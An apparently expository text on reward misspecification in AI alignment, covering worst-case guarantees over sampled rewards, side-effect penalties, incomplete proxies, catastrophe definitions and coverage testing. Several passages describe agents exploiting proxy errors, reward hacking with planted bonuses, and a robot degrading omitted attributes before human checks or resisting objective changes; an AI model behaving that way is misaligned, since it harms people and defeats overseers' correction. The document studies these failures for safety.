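Suppose the true reward $R^*$ is close to a weighted average of the sampled rewards $R_1,\dots,R_K$:

$$R^*(s,a)=\sum_i w_i R_i(s,a)+d(s,a),\qquad |d(s,a)|\le e.$$

The weights $w_i$ are unknown, but none is negative and they add up to 1. The number $e$ is the largest error in any single step. For any fixed policy $\pi$, values add up in the same way as rewards, so

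$$V^\pi_{R^*}=\sum_i w_i V^\pi_{R_i}+\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t d(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

A weighted average is never below the smallest number in it. The errors can subtract at most $e+\gamma e+\gamma^2e+\cdots=e/(1-\gamma)$. Therefore

$$V^\pi_{R^*}\;\ge\;\min_i V^\pi_{R_i}-\frac{e}{1-\gamma}.$$

Suppose a factory robot has one sampled reward for making widgets and one for keeping the equipment intact. With a discount factor of 0.99, its policy scores 60 on the first and 45 on the second, out of 100. If people want some mixture of the two and $e$ is 0.02, the policy is worth at least 43 to them, whatever the mixture. If $e$ is 0.45, the guaranteed value falls to zero.

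Maximin maximizes the lowest sampled score, so it makes this guarantee as strong as possible. A similar argument for minimax regret shows that the policy's regret under the true reward is at most its largest sampled regret plus $2e/(1-\gamma)$. The factor of 2 appears because the error can both lower the policy's own score and raise the best available one.

Adding rewards to the set can only reduce $e$, but it can also lower the worst score. In the extreme case where the set contains a reward and its opposite, every policy does badly on one of them, by Turner's no-free-lunch theorem. The designer therefore wants a set just broad enough to include what people might care about.

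A broad set of objectives needn't require much more data about the environment. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) considers all weighted averages of some known rewards and an agent that must learn from samples how its actions change the world. The amount of data that is enough to plan well for every average grows only logarithmically with the number of rewards. Going from 10 to 1,000 rewards multiplies the paper's upper bound by less than 2.4.

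### When the error is large

The error is large if none of the sampled rewards captures a distinction people care about. Suppose people value an intact calibration machine at 0.4 points per step, but none of the sampled rewards depends on whether it is intact. Every weighted average of those rewards then gives the same score whether the machine is intact or broken, so it must be wrong by at least 0.2 in one of the two cases. At a discount factor of 0.99, that weakens the guarantee by 20 points out of 100.

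A weighted average can also fail when people want two things to happen at the same time. Suppose one sampled reward gives 1 whenever a machine is running and another gives 1 whenever its operator is present, but the factory makes widgets only when both are true. A robot that runs the machine on odd steps and brings in the operator on even steps scores about 50 on each reward but makes no widgets. Here $e$ is at least 0.5, which correctly makes the guarantee vacuous.

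Random rewards are a poor choice for this kind of guarantee because a weighted average of 30 rewards has only 29 free weights, far too few to match the separate values of 1,000 states.

Even an error that looks small compared with the range of rewards can do a lot of damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a world with three states. The agent waits in a common state that gives no reward, passes through a preparation state that gives a reward of −1, reaches a goal state that gives a large reward, and returns to the common state. Suppose the goal's reward is 100 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. An agent that keeps repeating this cycle then averages 99 points every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step.

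Now suppose the proxy rewards preparation for its own sake, giving it 2 points instead of −1. Going round earns 1 proxy point per step, but staying in the preparation state earns 2, so the agent stays there forever. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the lowest possible average, even though the proxy was wrong by only 3 points in one state, on a scale from −1 to 100. For long-run averages, the guarantee is the worst sampled average minus $e$, which here is $2-3=-1$, equal to the agent's true average.

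Marklund and colleagues show that a standard way of learning rewards from human choices can produce this mistake. People often choose something because of what it leads to. For example, someone who dislikes vegetables may eat them to stay healthy, and the method treats that choice as evidence that they enjoy vegetables. Several reward models trained on the same choices would probably share the error.

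### Staying able to do well

An agent that only protects its attainable utility has no such guarantee, even if the true reward is exactly the average of two sampled rewards. Suppose it can go to any of three places and stay there, collecting these rewards at each step:

| Place | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

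If the agent destroys C, it can still earn 1 per step under reward 1 by going to A, and 1 per step under reward 2 by going to B. Neither attainable utility changes, so the penalty is zero at any strength. But the most it can earn under the average of the two rewards falls from 1 to 0.5 per step, even if it moves back and forth between A and B.

The earlier guarantee holds because a single policy does well on both rewards. Attainable utility allows a different policy for each reward, so it can stay the same even after the agent has lost the only policy that does well on both.

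Adding more rewards can increase the possible loss. Suppose there are 30 rewards, 30 places that each give one of them, and one more place that gives all 30. Destroying that last place leaves every attainable utility at 1 but reduces the best value under the average of the rewards from 1 to 1/30.

One remedy is to include mixtures of the rewards in the auxiliary set. If a mixture gives reward 1 a weight of $w$ and reward 2 a weight of $1-w$, destroying C lowers the mixture's attainable utility from 1 to the larger of $w$ and $1-w$. If $w$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average drop is 0.25. The designer still has to start with rewards that matter to people.

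### What random goals can detect

Suppose an agent can reach $N$ states and stay in any of them, and travel takes no time. Each of $K$ random rewards gives every state an independent value, with no ties. Each reward then has one favourite state, which is equally likely to be any of the $N$. If an accident makes one state unreachable, attainable utility changes only for rewards whose favourite it was. The chance that this happens for at least one of them is

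$$1-\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)^K.$$

With 1,000 states and 30 rewards, this is about 3 per cent. If the accident removes $m$ states, $m/N$ replaces $1/N$ in the formula.

| States lost out of 1,000 | 5 rewards | 30 rewards | 1,000 rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 3% | 63% |
| 10 | 5% | 26% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 41% | 96% | almost 100% |
| 500 | 97% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

This helps explain why five random rewards were enough in the gridworlds, where side effects closed off much of a tiny world. It also shows why random rewards can miss a small loss. Detecting the loss of a single state with 95 per cent probability takes about 3,000 random rewards, whereas 1,000 rewards, each for reaching a different state, would detect it with certainty.

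A change in attainable utility also has to be large enough to affect what the agent does. If the random values are uniform between 0 and 1, the best of $n$ states is worth $n/(n+1)$ on average. Losing half of 20 states lowers average attainable utility by about 4.5 per cent, but losing half of 1,000 lowers it by only 0.1 per cent, because the best remaining state is nearly as good. With the scale term and a $\lambda$ of 0.67, the penalties are about 0.03 and 0.0007. At the gridworlds' discount factor of 0.996, arriving one step later lowers the discounted reward by up to 0.004. Avoiding the penalty could therefore be worth a seven-step detour in the small world, but not even one extra step in the larger one. Distances also affected attainable utility in the real gridworlds, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

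The loss has a much larger effect if each random goal gives a reward of 1 at one state and 0 elsewhere. Losing half of the states then halves average attainable utility, however many states there are. The distribution of random rewards therefore matters for penalties as well as for training an agent to pursue those rewards.

Whether a loss is small in this sense depends on how the agent describes the world, not on how much people care about what was lost. If ten independent yes-or-no facts describe the world, it has 1,024 states, and making one fact permanently false removes half of them. This is true whether the fact is that a vase is intact or that a person is alive. Ruining a painting may remove a far smaller share. Suppose the agent can repaint the canvas in any of a million patterns except the original. Thirty random rewards would then have about a 0.003 per cent chance of detecting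 the loss, even if the original was a masterpiece.

Turner suggests using auxiliary rewards somewhat related to the task. A designer could train an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and reuse the learned Q-functions as penalties when the agent gets a more ambitious job. Each Q-function would make the agent careful about everything relevant to that earlier task. Somebody would still have to realise that a painting mattered in order to protect it this way.

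### When every objective leaves something out

Random rewards at least depend on every state the agent can distinguish, but people writing a set of objectives can leave the same thing out of all of them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies what happens when a robot keeps optimising an incomplete objective.

In their model, people care about several attributes and prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The proxy reward increases with each attribute it includes, but it leaves out at least one. If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one in the proxy.

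Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, but they put only the first two in the proxy. The sum of the squares of the four attributes can't exceed 100. The highest possible total for the four attributes is 20, with each at 5. The proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are both about 7.1 and the others are zero, for a total of about 14. In the simulation, overall utility rises at first and then falls.

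The loss can be much worse if an omitted attribute can keep getting worse. Suppose a factory's utility depends on production $x$ and worker safety $y$:

$$U=\big(1-\exp(-x)\big)+\big(1-\exp(-y)\big),\qquad x+y\le 2.$$

Each extra unit of production adds less value than the one before, and each further unit of safety lost does more harm. The robot's proxy includes only production.

| Production | Safety | Utility |
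|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 5 | −3 | −18.1 |
| 10 | −8 | −2,979 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimisation eventually pushes utility below any chosen level if two conditions hold. First, for every level of utility, the possible states at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the factory, if safety can't fall below zero, utility can't fall below 0.86, so the theorem doesn't show that every omission is catastrophic.

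A sampled set doesn't help if all its objectives leave out safety, because safety then affects neither the average of their scores nor the lowest score. But if the objectives leave out different things, one can include what another omits. If one objective is production and another is safety, a maximin robot, which maximizes the lower of the two scores, chooses 1 unit of each, which is the best possible outcome.

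A proxy that includes every attribute must still weigh them against each other. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, give the example of a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction. They prove that every efficient compromise, meaning one where improving either attribute would reduce the other, is the optimum of some proxy that values both. This includes a compromise with many meals and completely dissatisfied customers.

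In the factory example, though, a wrong weight does much less damage than an omission. If the proxy gives production ten times its proper weight, the robot stops at about 2.15 units of production and −0.15 of safety, with a utility of 0.72. Utility would fall to −18 only if the proxy gave production about 3,000 times its proper weight. Including something people care about can therefore be very useful, even if its weight is a guess.

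### Two remedies for an incomplete proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is to keep every attribute the proxy omits at its starting level. If the proxy is right about the other attributes while these stay fixed, any gain under the proxy is also a gain for people. Penalties for side effects are meant to do something similar without a list of what to keep fixed, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult. Keeping attributes fixed also prevents worthwhile trade-offs, such as giving up a little unneeded safety equipment for much higher production.

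People can also check on the robot regularly and update its proxy or switch it off. Without further assumptions, this doesn't protect against the worst case, because the robot might ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the next check. The safest choice would then be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for the ones in its proxy.

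With an efficient robot, people can choose the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use. For attribute $i$, with level $s_i$ and resource cost $C$, this sensitivity is

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}.$$

If the factory starts with no production and 2 units of safety, the sensitivities are 1 for production and 0.14 for safety. Rewarding production alone raises utility from 0.86 to 1.26. At that point the two sensitivities are equal, and somebody has to change the proxy or stop the robot. If nobody checks until production has reached 5, utility will have fallen to −18. The remedy therefore works only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how often people check on it, and doesn't prevent them from changing its objective.

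Neither remedy generally reaches the best state by itself, but a combination does. At each check, people put the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the robot keeps all the others fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to an optimal state if utility has diminishing returns and resource costs rise at a constant or increasing rate. Their result assumes that people can recognise every attribute's importance when they see the current state, even though they couldn't describe all their preferences in advance.

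### How much a failure costs

Regret measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible result, so it doesn't show whether people would have been better off without the agent. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes two other reference points.

The baseline value $V^\varnothing$ is the expected value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. Anything below it is harmful, but a robot that breaks a vase may fall only slightly below it. The orthogonal value $V^\perp$ is the expected value of a sequence of states that has nothing to do with what people want. Formally, the sequence is independent of the true reward and comes from the probability distribution with the shortest possible computer program. Performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic if

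$$V\le V^\varnothing-\eta\,\big(V^\varnothing-V^\perp\big).$$

When $\eta$ is 1, the agent has undone all the advantages that the present situation and people's continued efforts have over an arbitrary one.

Marklund and colleagues calculate the baseline and orthogonal values for a 48-by-48 grid with one place that people want to be near and one that they want to avoid. The world starts fairly near the good place, and people usually move it a step closer at each turn. With a discount factor of 0.9, the baseline value is about 7.8, of which about 4.1 comes from the starting position and 3.7 from people's later progress. The orthogonal value is zero because the good and bad places are equally likely to be anywhere.

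The highest possible score in this world is 10. An agent that scores 8.5 falls short of that but still does better than having no agent. One that scores 7 is mildly harmful. One that scores 0.78 destroys 90 per cent of the baseline value and is the only one of the three that seems catastrophic.

The worst possible value would also be a misleading reference point, because an agent with an unrelated goal is more likely to destroy what people value than to build what they hate most. Marklund and colleagues imagine somebody who has built a city in the game Minecraft and is afraid of spiders. Randomizing every block in the world would destroy the city, but it would almost certainly not produce a city of giant spiders. However, the argument that simple distributions are catastrophic in Minecraft is informal and depends on using an ordinary programming language.

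The baseline value also suggests a more useful form of the weighted-average guarantee. Suppose a policy improves on having no agent by at least $\Delta$ under every sampled reward. By the same proof, it improves on the baseline under the true reward by at least

$$\Delta-\frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and $e$ at 0.02, the agent is guaranteed to do more good than harm if it improves by more than 4 points on every sampled reward. A designer can calculate the improvement on each sampled reward, but has to estimate $e$ without knowing the true reward.

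### How much information a safe proxy needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues calculate how much a designer must communicate for a very capable agent to stay above a safety threshold $v$. Let $u$ be slightly more than the agent would achieve by maximising a reward unrelated to what people want. Let $p$ be the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that it can bring about any particular outcome. The number of bits is at least

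$$\frac1p\Big[v\log_2\frac vu+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-u}\Big].$$

If $v$ is 0.5 and $u$ is 0.01, the expression in brackets is about 2.3. If $p$ is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits of information about the true reward. A human choice between two options provides at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 billion comparisons. The factor of $1/p$ arises because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, and the proxy has to identify good ones among whichever ones turn out to be possible.

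Training ten reward models on the same comparisons doesn't avoid this limit, because together they contain no more information about people than the comparisons do. But the theorem assumes that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. A second version allows groups of equally good outcomes, but still assumes that the groups are unrelated. Real preferences have much more structure. Somebody who dislikes one kind of factory accident probably dislikes most others, so a proxy may need far less information than the formula suggests.

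The paper also proves that a less capable agent can be useful with very little information. For any positive number of bits, there is some proxy and some limit on optimisation with which the agent does better than the best policy chosen without information. The limit is a KL penalty, like the one in language-model training. The result requires that, among policies that look equally good without information, some are actually better than others. The theorem shows that a suitable penalty strength exists but doesn't provide a way to find it.

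### Testing coverage

A designer can test coverage with preferences that are already known. For example, a designer with 20 known preferences, such as keeping the machine intact and the floor clean, could leave some out of the sampled set, train the agent with the rest, and measure how well it satisfies the omitted ones. The gridworld experiments did this on a small scale by subtracting two points for a side effect, a penalty hidden from the agent. Comparing the results with what happens without an agent would also show whether a poor score reflects harm or just a missed opportunity.

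For an agent that scores policies on the sampled rewards, the designer can also estimate $e$. Given a known reward $R$ that is not in the set, a linear programme can find the weights that minimise

$$\max_{s,a}\Big|R(s,a)-\sum_i w_iR_i(s,a)\Big|.$$

If the result is 0.3 for the machine and 0.02 for the floor, the set needs another reward that depends on the machine.

A penalty on attainable utility requires a different test, because the example of places A, B and C has an error of zero. The designer can search for actions that receive a small penalty but greatly reduce attainable utility for a known preference outside the set. This search would find the destruction of C if the known preferences included the average of the two rewards.

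Designers can also plant errors in a proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes an experiment with a known true reward and proxies that add a bonus to the three transitions a bad policy uses most. The best policies for three such proxies ranked at only the 12th, 17th and 19th percentiles under the true reward. The experiment then measures how well human-style feedback corrects the proxy. A designer could use the same set-up to check whether a sampled set of objectives keeps an agent from exploiting the bonus.

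These tests should run longer than seems necessary, because utility usually rises before it falls in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. An agent can therefore pass a short test with an objective that would eventually do great harm. Testing at several levels of optimisation would help show where performance on the omitted preferences starts to decline.

### Failures that tests can miss

Testing randomly chosen situations is a poor way to find rare mistakes. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with two switches, where a proxy has the right value for three of the four settings but gives the highest score to the one that makes two trains collide. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings. If the proxy is wrong only about the one that causes a collision, and scores it highest, 10,000 random tests have less than a 1 per cent chance of including that setting, but an agent that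 maximises the proxy will choose it. The formula for the chance of including it is the same as for random goals and a single lost state.

Cross and colleagues prove a more general version for worlds described by continuous quantities, such as the positions of objects. Suppose a proxy passes a test if it is within a chosen tolerance of the true value in nearly all sampled situations. However small the tolerance and however few exceptions are allowed, some proxy that passes gives its highest score to the worst possible state. The proof constructs this proxy by adding a very narrow spike to the true value function at its lowest point. Few training methods would produce exactly that spike, and Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that such proxies exist, not that they are likely.

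A better test would include the states that the agent seeks out, because errors there would matter most. Cross and colleagues also suggest limiting optimisation, for example with a quantiliser, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of actions instead of always taking the best. At the junction with 20 switches, a quantiliser that picked from the top 1 per cent of settings would choose the collision about one time in 10,500. This is much safer than choosing it every time, but it may still be too often, and the quantiliser gives up some reward when the proxy is right.

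Known preferences may also be a biased sample of what people care about. If an agent protects all 20 preferences in a test, it could still fail on up to 14 per cent of similar ones, at 95 per cent confidence. This figure assumes that the 20 were chosen at random. In practice they are the preferences somebody managed to write down, which are probably easier to express using the agent's description of the world than the ones nobody has thought of.
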